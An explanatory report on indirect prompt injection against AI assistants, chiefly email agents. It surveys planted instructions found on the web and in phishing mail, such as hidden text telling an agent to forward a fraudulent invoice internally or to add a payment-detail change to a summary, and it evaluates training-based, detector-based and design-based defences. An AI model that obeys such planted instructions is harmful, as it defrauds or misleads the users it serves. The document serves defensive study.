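In *Indirect Prompt Injection in the Wild*, Khodayari, Acharya and Zhang (2026) examined 1.2 billion web addresses, about half of Common Crawl's October 2025 copy of the web. They confirmed 12,075 injections on 9,676 pages, or about eight pages in a million. The pages belonged to only 285 of the 24.8 million sites in the sample.

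The researchers found another 3,312 injections through Censys and Shodan, two search engines for machines connected to the internet, bringing the total to 15,387. They searched these two services directly for the attack phrases, so only the Common Crawl figures indicate how common injections are.

Both teams got many false positives, because many pages that contain the words of an attack are tutorials, research papers or news stories about attacks. Google searched for known phrases, its Gemini model judged whether each one belonged to the surrounding text, and people then reviewed the results. Khodayari and colleagues searched for 3,963 phrases and got 31,206 matches. They grouped similar matches, opened representative pages in a browser and reviewed the unresolved cases one by one. About half of the matches were genuine.

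The team made an exception only for headers, the technical notes a web server sends with each page. It accepted every match in a header as genuine, since such phrases have no ordinary use there. Headers account for 7,887 of the injections, slightly more than half.

The team then sorted the injections by what they seemed to be for. Some have more than one purpose, so the rows add up to more than the total:

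| Apparent purpose | Injections | Pages |
|---|---|---|
| Disrupt the AI, for instance by making it output random numbers | 8,894 | 7,311 |
| Protect personal data or copyright | 4,093 | 3,358 |
| Find out whether a visitor is an AI | 3,096 | 2,356 |
| Redirect the AI for no clear purpose | 2,632 | 1,460 |
| Promote a product, source or person | 1,521 | 1,257 |
| Steal data | 13 | 10 |

Nine of the 13 attempts to steal data asked only for the system prompt, and the other four asked for secrets.

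Site operators had written 78% of the injections. Another 20% were in material that sites host for others, such as job advertisements. Only 1.4% were in comments and other user contributions, the closest equivalent to an email from a stranger. Ines has little reason to worry about a site owner who tells AI crawlers to output nonsense, though this may be a nuisance to AI companies.

Many of the injections were also old. Of the pages with an archived copy from a year earlier, 66% already contained an injection then. People also reuse wording, with 54 templates accounting for 95% of cases.

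### How often the planted text works

Khodayari and colleagues took 100 different injections from their collection and asked 13 models to summarize the pages that contained them. Each model received every page in four forms, from bare text to the server's full response, for a total of 5,200 runs. The researchers read all the answers.

The models obeyed the injection in 81 runs, or 1.6%. Small open models that received only a page's plain text had the highest rate, 8%. Larger open models and closed commercial models obeyed in 2.4% to 3.4% of runs with the same plain text. Removing the formatting also removes the signs that a passage was hidden from human readers, and 87% of the injections in the collection were hidden. The plain-text results are the most relevant to email, because software that prepares messages for an assistant often strips formatting too.

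The rates for the other forms are low partly because the input was too long for some models. This caused errors in about a fifth of the runs with a page's full code and a quarter of those with the server's full response. In six runs, a model pointed out the injection but still obeyed it, for example by switching to German.

These rates are low, but the attacks were crude. Most of the injections were fixed texts that nobody had tuned to a particular model, and the models had no tools, so obeying an injection could spoil a summary but not leak a contract. The trials show that the injections people have planted on the web seldom work, but not how models would respond to a skilled attacker, whose messages succeeded far more often in laboratory tests.

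### What a web search misses

Both searches began with known phrases, so they would miss instructions that were worded differently, disguised or placed inside an image. Google's search covered the English-speaking web, and Khodayari and colleagues say theirs may miss other languages. Common Crawl leaves out pages behind a login and most social media. A site can also show the planted text only to AI agents, so that the archive saves a page without it.

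The search method affects the findings as well as the totals. Khodayari and colleagues searched for a list of phrases, many of them variations of an order to drop the current task. They report that 99% of the injections give the AI that order, and suggest that attackers rely on blunt orders instead of subtle persuasion. But the search would have missed a page that misleads a shopping agent with an invented award, because such a page contains none of the listed phrases. The 15,387 cases are therefore a minimum for one style of attack, as the researchers acknowledge, and they provide little evidence about social engineering of agents.

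### Hidden text aimed at security filters

Emails often pass through an AI-based security filter before an AI assistant reads them, so an attacker may have to fool both. In May 2026, Bertiger and Wescott of Sublime Security, an email security company, wrote that most of the injections they saw were aimed at the filter. Attacks that push an AI into doing something forbidden, the kind that makes headlines, accounted for less than 1%, presumably of injection attempts rather than of all email, though they did not specify. They described attacks on agents that manage mailboxes as mostly demonstrations, and expected few real ones until such agents became normal.

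One example is a fraudulent notice about expiring cloud storage, with hidden text copied from a genuine Adidas newsletter. Another is a fake health insurance announcement with a hidden passage from a romance novel. The sender hopes that a filter weighing the whole message will classify it as harmless. Sublime's filter stopped both messages.

Neither text tells an AI to do anything, so whether either is a prompt injection depends on the definition. Sublime Security's *Shut down prompt injection attacks targeting AI email agents and tools* calls attempts to mislead a filter "indirect" injection and attempts to make an email agent act "direct" injection. NIST would class an email that hijacks an agent as indirect. Mimecast's *Prompt injection vs. scanner evasion*, from another email security company, treats most of the hidden text that security teams find as scanner evasion, a practice older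 than language models. It reserves the term "prompt injection" for hidden instructions to an AI. Two companies that receive identical mail could therefore report very different numbers of prompt injections.

Some messages contain instructions for the AI filter. SC Media's *Malicious email with prompt injection targets AI-based scanners* describes a false Booking.com invoice, sent on 6 September 2025, with hidden text instructing any language model to classify the email as harmless. TechNadu's *Gmail Hidden Prompts Suggest Attackers Attempt AI Prompt Injection* describes a phishing campaign against Gmail users that contained text seemingly designed to keep an AI reasoning endlessly. The researcher who found the text was not certain of its purpose and said it might be meaningless padding or a false trail.

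A month after Bertiger and Wescott's article, Sublime published a case closer to the demonstrations. Scholten and Filar (2026), in *Adversarial prompt injection payload for evading AI-based detection*, describe emails that offered a shared document and linked to a page for stealing passwords. Far below the visible message was a passage disguised as technical data from the reader's web browser, written as though an AI were explaining how it worked. The attacker apparently wanted the security filter to mistake this for its own reasoning and overlook the link. Scholten and Filar stress that this filter was the campaign's AI target, and that the theft still depended on a person clicking the link and typing in a password.

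### Millions of emails with invisible characters

Microsoft searched its customers' email for instructions hidden in characters that software can read but that do not appear on the screen, and found the characters being used for a different purpose. Security researchers drew attention to these characters in 2025 by showing that an attacker could write a whole instruction in them. The first version of Microsoft's search kept matching harmless messages that contained the flag emojis of England, Scotland or Wales, because the codes for these flags include the same characters. After Microsoft excluded the flags, most of the remaining matches came from email security software and from researchers running tests.

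On 8 February 2026, the search matched about 21,000 messages. The next day it matched more than 1.3 million, and on the busiest day it matched 2.37 million. The volume declined from late February but stayed high until mid-May, with a pause nearly every weekend. About 96% of the matches came from senders whose names suggested business loans.

In the messages Microsoft examined, the sender had put an invisible character in the middle of words such as "funding", so that a filter looking for those words would miss them. The messages contained no instructions to an AI. The invisible characters seem to have achieved little against Microsoft, whose other checks flagged more than 99% of the messages.

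Anyone who treated these characters as proof of prompt injection would have wrongly recorded millions of attacks a day, and the risk of such an error makes other reports of rapid growth hard to interpret. In May 2026, *Comment les attaques par injection de prompt transmises par email peuvent cibler* (Addison, 2026) reported that the number of customer installations where the security company Darktrace saw signs of possible injection attempts had risen 90% since late 2025. This figure counts installations with a suspicious message, so it can't show how many attacks there were. The loan emails were circulating for much of that period, though they may have had little effect on the figure because Darktrace looks for clusters of phrases that resemble instructions to an AI. Still, Addison acknowledges that the company cannot always identify a case with certainty.

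### Two campaigns against email assistants

*Cybercriminals Turn to Indirect Prompt Injection Attacks* (Underhill, 2026) reports that criminals were developing tools for indirect prompt injection against AI agents by August 2026. In October, two security companies described emails meant to influence both the recipient and their assistant.

Barracuda published the first case on 7 October, according to *Attackers Hide AI Prompt Injections Inside Phishing Emails* (Mascellino, 2026). The email looked like internal correspondence and had the same address as sender and recipient. It included the password for its locked attachment, and opening the attachment would have led to stolen login details or malicious software. If the recipient ignored the email, hidden instructions could make an AI assistant present it as legitimate or urgent when summarizing the inbox. Barracuda did not say how many people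 received it.

Barracuda also described an invoice with hidden text that told the summarizing AI to add an invented priority task of changing a supplier's payment details. An employee who trusts the misleading summary could then make the change themselves, so even an assistant with very few permissions and no tools for sending mail or making payments could be useful to the attacker.

Sublime observed the second campaign on 22 October and published a report on it four days later. *Prompt Injection Goes After the Inbox* (Trent, 2026) describes emails sent mainly to financial controllers, who oversee a company's accounts. The emails appeared to come from a co-founder or chief executive of the recipient's own company and contained an invoice for about $88,000 in the name of a North American cybersecurity firm. A forged reply thread made the purchase look already under way, and a 10% discount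 that was about to expire gave the controller a reason to hurry.

So far this was ordinary invoice fraud. The million emails that Microsoft (2026) reported in September used much the same pretext on accounts departments, with a forged thread between the chief executive and the software company ServiceNow and a request for nearly $50,000. The October emails also contained an instruction, in invisible characters, for an AI agent to forward the email, with the PDF invoice unchanged, to what looked like an accounts payable address at the recipient's company. The attacker seems to have researched each company to write the address.

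The instruction asked the agent to forward an email within the company, not to steal data or make a payment, so a rule that stops an agent from writing to outsiders would not have blocked it. The invoice would have reached the accounts staff from the controller's own mailbox, and they could easily have taken that as approval. The controller might also have believed the visible message, which gave the attack a second way to work.

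Sublime tried the email on several models. Some never mentioned the hidden text, some included it in their summaries, and some recognised the attack and recommended reporting the message. Trent does not report that any model forwarded the email, so the tests do not show whether a real agent would have obeyed. A model that did not mention the hidden text did not necessarily resist it, because some software removes invisible characters before the model receives the message.

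It is also unclear whether the campaign made any money. Trent doesn't say how many emails were sent or name any company that paid. Sublime could detect the emails that reached its customers, but agents were most likely to act on them at companies without such detection. Trent expects other criminals to copy the technique, as they copied fraudulent QR codes and calendar invitations once those proved profitable. This is plausible, but nobody has yet shown that an invoice earns more with an instruction to an email agent than without one.

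### Job applicants, researchers and advertisers

Some people who plant instructions would not think of themselves as attackers. Khodayari and colleagues found 48 injections that promoted job candidates to AI screening systems. Barracuda's examples include a résumé with hidden text instructing the screening tool to rate the candidate 10 out of 10. A search of the public web will miss most such cases, because applicants upload their résumés to private systems. Employers also use the technique to identify applicants who have an agent fill in the application form. The form can contain instructions that only an AI would follow.

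In July 2025, the Japanese newspaper Nikkei reported finding hidden instructions in 17 research papers posted online, with lead authors at 14 institutions. The text was white or extremely small and asked AI reviewers for a favourable assessment. One co-author defended it as a countermeasure against lazy reviewers who use AI. That defence would be more convincing if the hidden text had asked for an odd word that would expose an AI-written review. A request for praise benefits the paper's authors when a reviewer relies on AI, but doesn't reveal that the reviewer did so.

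Businesses also try to plant recommendations in AI assistants. In February 2026, Microsoft reported finding more than 50 different prompts written to do this, from 31 companies. Typically, a web page had a button that offered to summarize it with AI. Clicking the button opened the reader's own assistant with a request already filled in, and the request also told the assistant to remember the company as a trusted source. Because the instruction arrived as if the user had typed it, a model trained to distrust outside content would have had little reason to reject it. Laboratory tests have shown that planted notes can influence an assistant many sessions later, but Microsoft counted only attempts, so its figures don't show how many assistants went on to give biased advice.

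Part of this activity already looks like a routine marketing service. Google found one elaborate injection that an automated tool for improving search rankings seemed to have generated and inserted into a website. The harm to each reader may be small, such as a slightly worse choice of accountant, but a company doing this has an incentive to reach as many assistants as possible. It also has less reason than a thief to fear being caught.

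### The top-ranked risk

Hive Security notes that OWASP, a non-profit that publishes guidance on software security, ranks prompt injection first among the risks to applications built on language models. Injections against email agents are nonetheless rare. OWASP's list is advice to developers about which weaknesses to deal with, and it relies largely on expert judgement instead of a count of victims. It also covers direct injection, by people who type to a chatbot themselves. A weakness can deserve first place because almost every product has it, nobody can fully fix it and the damage could be severe, even if few criminals have exploited it so far.

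The ranking is a good reason to limit what an email agent can do, but a firm can't use it to estimate its chance of losing money this year. A firm that receives false invoices every week probably has more to fear from those than from prompt injection. Some accounts still treat the ranking as evidence of losses. Hive Security writes that prompt injection has moved from theory to flaws in real products "with real data exfiltration", but its leading example is EchoLeak, which researchers demonstrated and has no known victims.

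### Why so few victims are known

Addison wrote in May 2026 that prompt injection had only a handful of confirmed victims, without naming any. Both of Addison's examples, ShadowLeak and a browser attack called HashJack, were demonstrations of what an attacker could do. The number of victims that the public hears about is roughly

$$V = N \times a \times s \times r,$$

where $N$ is the number of malicious messages, $a$ the share that reach an agent with the access and tools the attacker needs, $s$ the share of those that succeed, and $r$ the share of successes that somebody discovers and makes public. Suppose attackers send 100,000 messages, 5% reach a suitable agent, 1% of those succeed and victims report one success in ten. There would then be 50 victims, of whom the public would know about five. A low $V$ could result from a low value of any of the four terms, so each needs its own evidence.

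The evidence that attackers have made few attempts is the strongest. Google found little serious data theft on the web, and Khodayari and colleagues found 13 attempts among 15,387 injections. In email, Sublime mainly saw attempts to trick filters until the autumn of 2026. Criminals also have an easy alternative, since they can send people a million false invoices without learning how each company's assistant works. Google suggests that attackers long considered indirect injection exotic and difficult, and expects this to change as agents become more capable. However, all these counts come from searches for known patterns, so they would probably miss a spy who sent one carefully written email to each of 20 companies.

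A shortage of suitable agents could explain why criminals have not tried harder. Bertiger and Wescott give this reason for expecting few attacks on mailbox agents for now. The explanation is reasonable for fraud that needs an agent to forward invoices or make payments, but weaker for data theft, because EchoLeak needed no tool for sending mail and worked on an assistant that thousands of businesses already had.

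Defences probably help, especially against bulk mail. In a hypothetical campaign of a million emails, if 1% of recipients had a suitable agent and each agent obeyed 0.5% of the time (the rate for Claude Opus 4.5 in Gray Swan's competition), the attacker would succeed about 50 times without a mail filter. A filter that stopped 99% of the emails, as Microsoft's checks did with the loan campaign, would reduce the expected number of successes to 0.5. Bertiger and Wescott think that attackers may have turned to other methods because developers now plan for prompt injection from the start. But strong defences against bulk mail do not rule out targeted attacks, as the ReLeak attacks on Copilot showed.

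Poor detection matters most for stolen data, because the victim of an attack like EchoLeak or ShadowLeak would have little reason to suspect anything. Fraud victims are more likely to learn that something went wrong, because missing money is easier to notice than a copied file, but they may still misunderstand the cause. If an agent had forwarded one of the October invoices and the accounts staff had paid it, investigators would have found a message from the controller's mailbox and might well have blamed the controller. They would have had to inspect the email's underlying code to find the hidden instruction. Some losses recorded as ordinary invoice fraud could therefore involve an AI agent, although no evidence shows that any do.

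The main reason no fraud victims are known is most likely that attackers have made few attempts. This is less certain for data theft, because a small number of successful attacks could have gone unnoticed. Microsoft and Google are best placed to settle the question, since each runs both a mail service and an assistant that reads the mail. They could count how often an assistant took an action its user had not requested after reading a message that a filter later identified as malicious.

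## Trials of trained resistance and detection

The model behind Ines's assistant may ignore the paragraph planted in the tile supplier's email, or separate software may notice the attack and step in. Developers like both approaches because the assistant keeps all its tools. But both depend on judgments that are sometimes wrong, unlike restrictions that hold even when an attacker has fooled the model.

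### Training a model to rank its sources

Wallace, Xiao and colleagues (2024), in *The Instruction Hierarchy*, ranked the developer's system prompt above the user's messages and put the results of tool calls last. They then trained OpenAI's GPT-3.5 Turbo to follow the ranking:

- To teach it to accept compatible instructions, they split requests such as one for a 20-line poem in Spanish into pieces, gave the pieces different ranks, and trained the model to write the same poem as before.
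- To teach it to ignore attacks, they had another model plant instructions in search results. They trained GPT-3.5 Turbo to give the answer it would have given without them.

The model became more resistant even to jailbreaks, which the researchers had left out of its training, but it also refused some harmless requests. For simplicity, they had treated every instruction in a tool result as an attack. An assistant that strictly followed that rule could not work through a to-do list even if Ines asked it to.

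Guo, Ceron Uribe and colleagues (2026), in *IH-Challenge*, write the ranking as a formula. Let $B_0$ be all possible responses and $C_i$ the responses that satisfy the instructions of source $i$, counting down from the most trusted. Then

$$B_i = \begin{cases} B_{i-1} \cap C_i & \text{if this leaves at least one response,} \\ B_{i-1} & \text{otherwise.} \end{cases}$$

The model thus obeys a lower-ranked source only when it can do so without disobeying a higher one. Taken literally, this rule would not protect Ines, because an assistant can forward the fee agreement and still summarize her mail. Wallace and colleagues had closed this gap by telling the model to ignore unrelated instructions as well as contradictory ones.

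Guo and colleagues trained GPT-5-Mini against a second model, which wrote a message that conflicted with a higher-ranked instruction, tried it on the current version of GPT-5-Mini and revised it. A short program checked which instruction GPT-5-Mini had followed. The tasks were deliberately easy, such as keeping a PIN secret, so that a failure nearly always meant GPT-5-Mini had obeyed the wrong source.

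After the training, GPT-5-Mini's average resistance across 16 tests rose from 84.1% to 94.1%, and its resistance to people who adapted their attacks rose from 63.8% to 88.2%. The quality of its ordinary conversation fell slightly, with its answers beating those of an older model, o1, in 66% of comparisons, down from 71%. Most of the tests set a user's instructions against a developer's, so they are weaker evidence of resistance to instructions in a stranger's email. *Steering Instruction Hierarchies at Inference Time* (2026) reports that models can still give too much weight to a lower-ranked request after this kind of training.

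### Preference training on injected examples

StruQ and SecAlign train a model to follow its instruction and ignore any others in the data. As *May I have your Attention?* (2025) explains, both put reserved markers between the instruction and the data. A filter deletes any copies of the markers from the data, so an attacker can't fake the boundary.

StruQ adds a stray instruction to the data in each training example and trains the model to answer the genuine one. In *SecAlign*, Chen, Chaudhuri and colleagues (2024) argue that this is not enough, because a language model can produce so many different outputs that making the right answer more likely hardly makes the wrong one less likely. SecAlign therefore shows the model both answers during training.

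To build an example, Chen and colleagues take an exercise from an ordinary training set and add the instruction from another exercise to its data. The preferred answer, $y_w$, responds to the genuine instruction, and the rejected answer, $y_l$, responds to the stray one. The training set already contains both answers, so nobody has to write or label anything. Training compares the current model, $\pi_\theta$, with a copy saved beforehand, $\pi_{\text{ref}}$. For the combined input $x$, the change in how readily the model gives an answer $y$ is

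$$g(y) = \log \pi_\theta(y \mid x) - \log \pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x),$$

and training minimises

$$\mathcal{L} = -\log \sigma\big(\beta\,[\,g(y_w) - g(y_l)\,]\big).$$

Here $\sigma$ converts any number to a value between 0 and 1, and $\beta$ is a constant. The loss shrinks as the model favours the right answer over the wrong one by a wider margin than the old copy did.

Chen and colleagues tested two small models with automatically optimised attacks that tried to make them print a fixed phrase:

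| Model | No defence | StruQ | SecAlign |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral 7B | 89% | 27% | 1% |
| Llama 3 8B | 97% | 45% | 8% |

They found no loss of usefulness with SecAlign, but *A Critical Evaluation of Defenses against Prompt Injection Attacks* (2025) found that both SecAlign and StruQ reduced it. The loss was larger when He and colleagues used the models as agents. Llama 3 8B completed 35% of AgentDojo's banking and Slack tasks without a defence, 24% with SecAlign and 18% with StruQ. Both defences stopped all the fixed attacks, but that protection isn't worth halving the work an assistant completes.

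*Meta-SecAlign* (2025), the successor to SecAlign, varied the position of the stray instruction, which SecAlign had always put at the end of the data. In He and colleagues' tests, its 70-billion-parameter version completed 78% of tasks, compared with 60% for the Llama model it was trained from. The gain came mostly because the training also taught the model to write tool calls without formatting errors. Fixed attacks succeeded against it 0.8% of the time. Gong and colleagues' results for the same model were less reassuring, since attacks that sought a subtly wrong answer worked far more often than unrelated ones.

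### Marking and cleaning untrusted text

Spotlighting requires no training. The software marks untrusted text, for example with a distinctive symbol before and after each email, and the system prompt tells the model to treat marked text as material to work on rather than instructions to follow. Spotlighting added little time when He and colleagues tested it with Gemini 2.5 Flash, taking 12.6 seconds per task compared with 11.5 without it. However, attacks on that model succeeded 18.3% of the time with spotlighting and 16.9% without it. On Llama 3.3 70B, the rates were 14.1% with spotlighting and 15.5% without it.

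Similar markers had greatly raised GPT-4's separation score in Zverev and colleagues' experiment. But their probes were harmless questions, while the most successful AgentDojo attacks are disguised as messages from the user. If a model mistakes such an attack for a real user message, the markers around it are unlikely to stop the model from following it.

Cleaning removes text that a person would not see. It deletes invisible characters and, in an HTML email, can also delete words that a mail program would hide. This would have removed the hidden instruction from the invoices sent to financial controllers in October 2026. A crude filter can damage genuine messages, because some emojis and some languages, including Persian, need invisible characters. Cleaning does not remove instructions written in visible text, so it would not help against AgentDojo's attacks.

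### Separate detectors

Before the agent reads an email or document, a detector scores how suspicious the text is. If the score is above a chosen threshold, the software withholds the text, removes the suspicious part or stops the task. Lowering the threshold catches more attacks but causes more false alarms. Many detectors are small classifiers trained on examples of attacks. PromptArmor instead uses a general-purpose language model to find and delete injected instructions.

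In He and colleagues' tests with Gemini 2.5 Flash, a classifier called PIGuard cut the average success rate of fixed attacks from 16.9% to 0.9%, but it also cut the share of tasks the agent completed when not under attack from 58% to 35%. PromptArmor lowered attack success to 0.5% and still let the agent complete 54% of tasks, though each task took almost twice as long as with no defence. In *AgentSentry*, Zhang, Xu and colleagues (2026) found that another classifier intervened in more than 60% of harmless tasks.

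### Why most alarms may be false

Even a detector that seldom makes mistakes can produce mostly false alarms if attacks are rare. Suppose a firm receives 100,000 emails a month and 10 of them contain an injected instruction. Its detector catches 90% of attacks and wrongly flags 1% of harmless emails:

| | Flagged | Not flagged | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attacks | 9 | 1 | 10 |
| Harmless emails | 1,000 | 98,990 | 99,990 |

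Of the 1,009 flagged emails, only 9 are attacks, so more than 99% of the alarms are false. In general, if $\pi$ is the share of emails that are attacks, $d$ the share of attacks detected and $f$ the false-alarm rate, then

$$P(\text{attack} \mid \text{alarm}) = \frac{d\pi}{d\pi + f(1-\pi)}.$$

Cutting the false-alarm rate to 0.1% would still leave about 100 false alarms for every 9 real alarms. For half the alarms to be real, the detector could flag only about one in 11,000 harmless emails.

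Whether the firm can tolerate the false alarms depends on what happens after an alarm. If the software deletes flagged emails, the firm loses 1,000 genuine messages a month. If staff have to review flagged emails, they will soon learn to click "allow" without reading them. A milder response, such as making the assistant ask before it sends anything, may make that many false alarms acceptable.

Benchmarks can hide this problem because so many of their cases are attacks. Tests by He and colleagues used 882 attacked cases and 92 harmless tasks, while almost all of a real firm's mail is harmless.

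### Tracing a tool call to its cause

Two defences from 2026 examine the agent's proposed action instead of judging the email alone. He and colleagues' AttriGuard tests whether the agent would still make a tool call if the text it had read could inform it but not direct it. When Ines's assistant proposes to search for the fee agreement, AttriGuard works as follows:

1. The software holds the tool call before carrying it out.
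2. Another language model rewrites the emails and other tool results. It keeps the facts but turns commands into neutral reports, so the planted paragraph becomes a statement that the message requests a copy of the agreement.
3. The assistant's model receives Ines's request, its own earlier actions and the rewritten text, and proposes its next action again.
4. If it proposes the same call, the software carries out the original one. If it proposes the same tool with different details, a language model judges whether the original call fits Ines's request. If it does not propose that tool at all, the software blocks the call and tells the assistant to get on with the summary.

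The idea behind the test is a quantity that He and colleagues call the control effect of a tool call $c$:

$$\mathrm{CE}_t(c) = \log p_t(c) - \log p_t^{(0)}(c).$$

Here $p_t(c)$ is the probability that the agent makes the call with the original text, and $p_t^{(0)}(c)$ is the probability that it does so when the text can no longer steer the agent. Opening the nine messages is likely either way, so its control effect is close to zero. The search for the fee agreement is likely only with the original email, so its control effect is large. Companies don't usually reveal these probabilities for their models, so AttriGuard instead checks whether the call reappears.

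An assistant that always works from the rewritten text loses details. In a test without attacks, this reduced the share of tasks GPT-4.1 mini completed from 71% to 62%.

AttriGuard reduced the success rate of four fixed styles of attack to zero on both Gemini 2.5 Flash and Llama 3.3 70B. When there was no attack, Gemini completed 67% of tasks with AttriGuard and 58% without it, while Llama completed 54% with it and 60% without it. With AttriGuard, tasks took about three times as long, and Llama processed about twice as much text. Long tasks are affected most because every genuine tool call has to pass AttriGuard's test. If each call had a 1% chance of being wrongly blocked, a task with 18 calls would have a 17% chance of at least one false alarm.

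AgentSentry, by Zhang and colleagues, uses a similar comparison but tries to repair the task instead of only blocking a call:

1. After each tool result arrives, the software saves the agent's state and holds its next action.
2. It replaces the user's request with a fixed question about whether the new text is trying to control the agent. The model's answer identifies any suspicious passages.
3. The software removes those passages and runs the agent again with the user's real request, without carrying anything out.
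4. If the proposed action disappears and the passages had called for an action of their own, AgentSentry treats the agent as hijacked. It also compares several consecutive steps, to catch text that takes effect slowly.
5. The agent continues from the cleaned text. The software allows an action only if its important details, such as the recipient, have support in the request or the remaining evidence.

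Zhang and colleagues tested both defences on a later version of AgentDojo. These are averages for GPT-4o, GPT-3.5 Turbo and Qwen3-Max:

| Defence | Attack success | User's task completed under attack | Task completed without attack | Harmless tasks in which the defence intervened |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 33% | 49% | 79% | 0% |
| AttriGuard | 4% | 72% | 74% | 23% |
| AgentSentry | 0% | 76% | 77% | 4% |

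None of the 949 attacks on each model succeeded against AgentSentry. Much of its advantage comes from continuing the task after an alarm. In one set of office tasks, the agent completed 92% under attack, but only 55% when AgentSentry stopped at the alarm instead. On harmless tasks with Qwen3-Max, AgentSentry increased the average time from 17 to 38 seconds and the amount of text processed 2.5-fold.

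Zhang and colleagues report worse results for AttriGuard than its creators did. The two teams used different models and attacks, which may explain the gap, but researchers also have more reason to tune their own defence than a rival's. The same caution applies to AgentSentry's zero until another team tests it. Zhang and colleagues also ran a harder test, with attacks that took effect after a delay, passed through memory or came in pieces. In that test, 11 of 96 attacks succeeded against AgentSentry and 71 against AttriGuard.

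Neither method can verify the claims in an email. If Ines asks her assistant to pay the tile supplier and a thief has sent a false account number, the number will remain after AttriGuard's rewriting and the payment will appear to follow from her request. The study by He and colleagues also excludes attacks that only change the text of an answer, such as a false delivery date in a summary. In another test, two of the attacks that got past AgentSentry presented a false recipient as an ordinary fact.

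### Training against an automated attacker

Developers can also build resistance into the model by training it against an attacker that keeps improving. Wallace, Choquette-Choo and colleagues (2026), in *GPT-Red*, describe how OpenAI did this:

1. They take an ordinary agent task and choose one place where an outsider could write, such as the body of an email, and a harmful goal.
2. GPT-Red writes an attack, tries it on the defending model, sees what happens and revises it.
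3. The software puts the final attack in place and lets the defending model carry on with the task.
4. GPT-Red earns a reward if the attack works and follows the rules. The defending model earns one for resisting and completing the user's task, so it can't win by refusing to do anything.
5. Training adjusts both models, and the cycle repeats.

OpenAI trained its attacking model, GPT-Red, against many defending models because it tended to settle on a narrow range of tricks when it faced only one. OpenAI then used GPT-Red's attacks to train GPT-5.6. According to OpenAI's *GPT‑Red* (2026), GPT-Red succeeded against the older GPT-5.1 in 84% of scenarios in a copy of Gray Swan's competition, while human contestants succeeded in 13%. Wallace and colleagues caution that people may still think of kinds of attack that GPT-Red would not.

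GPT-5.6 withstood every human-written attack the researchers reran from the 2025 competition. It did less well on harder tests with attacks or tasks kept out of training, where it resisted between just over 50% and 89% of the time. In one of these tests, the researchers trained it on the weaker half of a set of GPT-Red's attacks and tested it on the stronger half. Some of the failures may be scoring errors, but the model had clearly not learned to resist everything its attacker could produce. OpenAI reports no loss of general ability.

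Google DeepMind (2025) described a similar automated system that constantly attacks Gemini, and OpenAI's *Continuously hardening ChatGPT Atlas against prompt injection attacks* (2025) described one that attacks its browser agent.

### Google's layers in Workspace

Google combines several of these methods in Workspace, its package of office programs that includes Gmail and Docs. Google's *Mitigating prompt injection attacks with a layered defense strategy* (2025) describes the protection around Gemini, which Google had already trained on attacks:

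1. Classifiers look for malicious instructions in emails and files. Depending on how much they find, the software drops the unsafe material or blocks the whole response.
2. The software surrounds the remaining content with reminders to do the user's task and ignore any instructions in the content.
3. It removes suspicious links from Gemini's answer and does not load images from outside addresses, which closes the route that EchoLeak used in Copilot.
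4. It asks the user to confirm some risky actions, such as deleting a calendar event.
5. After stopping an attack, it tells the user and links to an explanation.

Gavish (2026), in *Google Workspace’s continuous approach to mitigating indirect prompt injections*, explains how Google keeps these layers up to date. Staff, automated attackers and outside researchers look for new attacks, and Google catalogues each one. Software generates variants of these attacks, which Google uses to retrain its classifiers and Gemini and to revise the reminders. Retraining takes time, so engineers can block an urgent threat first by changing a rule. They measure the effect of a new defence by attacking products such as Gmail and Docs with it switched on and then off.

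Google's method is a sensible way to test a defence, but the company hasn't published the success rates. Outsiders also can't work out the combined protection by multiplying the layers' miss rates, because an attacker looks for a message that every layer misses, and a classifier and a model trained on the same catalogue may miss the same attacks. Multiplying would work only if the layers missed attacks independently, in which case three layers that each missed 10% would together let through one attack in 1,000.

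### When the attacker adapts

*The Attacker Moves Second* (Nasr, Carlini and colleagues, 2025) tested 12 published defences, including spotlighting, StruQ and Meta-SecAlign, and found that most failed more than 90% of the time against attackers who adapted to them. A low success rate for fixed attacks therefore doesn't show that a defence works. A convincing test needs an attacker who knows the defence, sees how it responds and can try many times. It should also include skilled human attackers, who may find weaknesses that automated attacks miss.

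He and colleagues ran a test of this kind on 61 AgentDojo cases, with up to 200 attempts at each:

| Defence | Model | Fixed attacks | Adaptive attacks |
|---|---|---|---|
| PIGuard | Gemini 2.5 Flash | 5% | 52% |
| PromptArmor | Gemini 2.5 Flash | 0% | 30% |
| Meta-SecAlign | Llama 3.3 70B | 2% | 25% |
| AttriGuard | Gemini 2.5 Flash | 0% | 7% |
| AttriGuard | Llama 3.3 70B | 0% | 10% |

PromptArmor and AttriGuard looked equally effective against fixed attacks on Gemini, but PromptArmor failed more than four times as often once the attacker adapted. Raising the limit to 500 attempts produced no more successes against AttriGuard on Gemini. Every attack that got past AttriGuard tried to make the agent visit a website that could plausibly have helped with the task.

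AttriGuard comes close to meeting the standard, but its creators ran the test themselves and used only an automated attacker. The attacks succeeded in 4 of 61 cases, a sample so small that the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 2% to 16%. AgentSentry's test was weaker. Zhang and colleagues tried 36 attack variations aimed at how it works, but only 19 succeeded even without a defence, and AgentSentry stopped 17 of those. GPT-Red and Gray Swan's human contestants have both attacked OpenAI's recent models, and the published success rates are low but not zero.

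*Adaptive Evaluation of Out-of-Band Defenses Against Prompt Injection in LLM Agents* (2026) argues that confidence in defences that check an agent's actions is premature, because researchers have mostly tested them on fixed attacks. In an early independent test, Ma and colleagues ran an inexpensive adaptive attack on ten defences. On GPT-4o mini, PIGuard had blocked every fixed attack, but 28% of the adaptive ones succeeded. Some of the ten offered real protection, especially those that restrict what the whole system can do instead of relying on a model to recognise an attack.

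## Designs that limit what a deceived agent can do

Some defences are designed to limit what an attacker can gain when a message deceives the model, on the assumption that one eventually will. The oldest principle of this kind is **least privilege**, which means giving a program only the access its job requires. If Ines's assistant only summarizes her mail, it should have no tool for sending mail.

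### Three abilities that are dangerous together

Ines's assistant has the lethal trifecta because it can search her old mail, read messages from strangers and write to anyone. In *The lethal trifecta for AI agents*, Willison (2025) advises people who connect their own tools to avoid this combination entirely, because no vendor can fix one that the user assembled.

Meta's *Agents Rule of Two* (2025) turns this into a rule for developers. Within one session, an agent should have at most two of these properties:

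- it processes untrusted input;
- it has access to private data or sensitive systems;
- it can change things or communicate with outsiders.

An agent that needs all three should not work without supervision, such as a person who approves its actions. Meta applies the rule to an email assistant in three ways, each of which would cost Ines something:

| What the developer restricts | Meta's version | What Ines would lose |
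|---|---|---|
| Untrusted input | The assistant reads mail only from trusted senders | Help with enquiries from new clients |
| Private data | The assistant has no access to sensitive data or systems | Answers based on earlier correspondence |
| Outgoing mail | The assistant writes only to trusted recipients, or after a person has checked the draft | Automatic replies to strangers |

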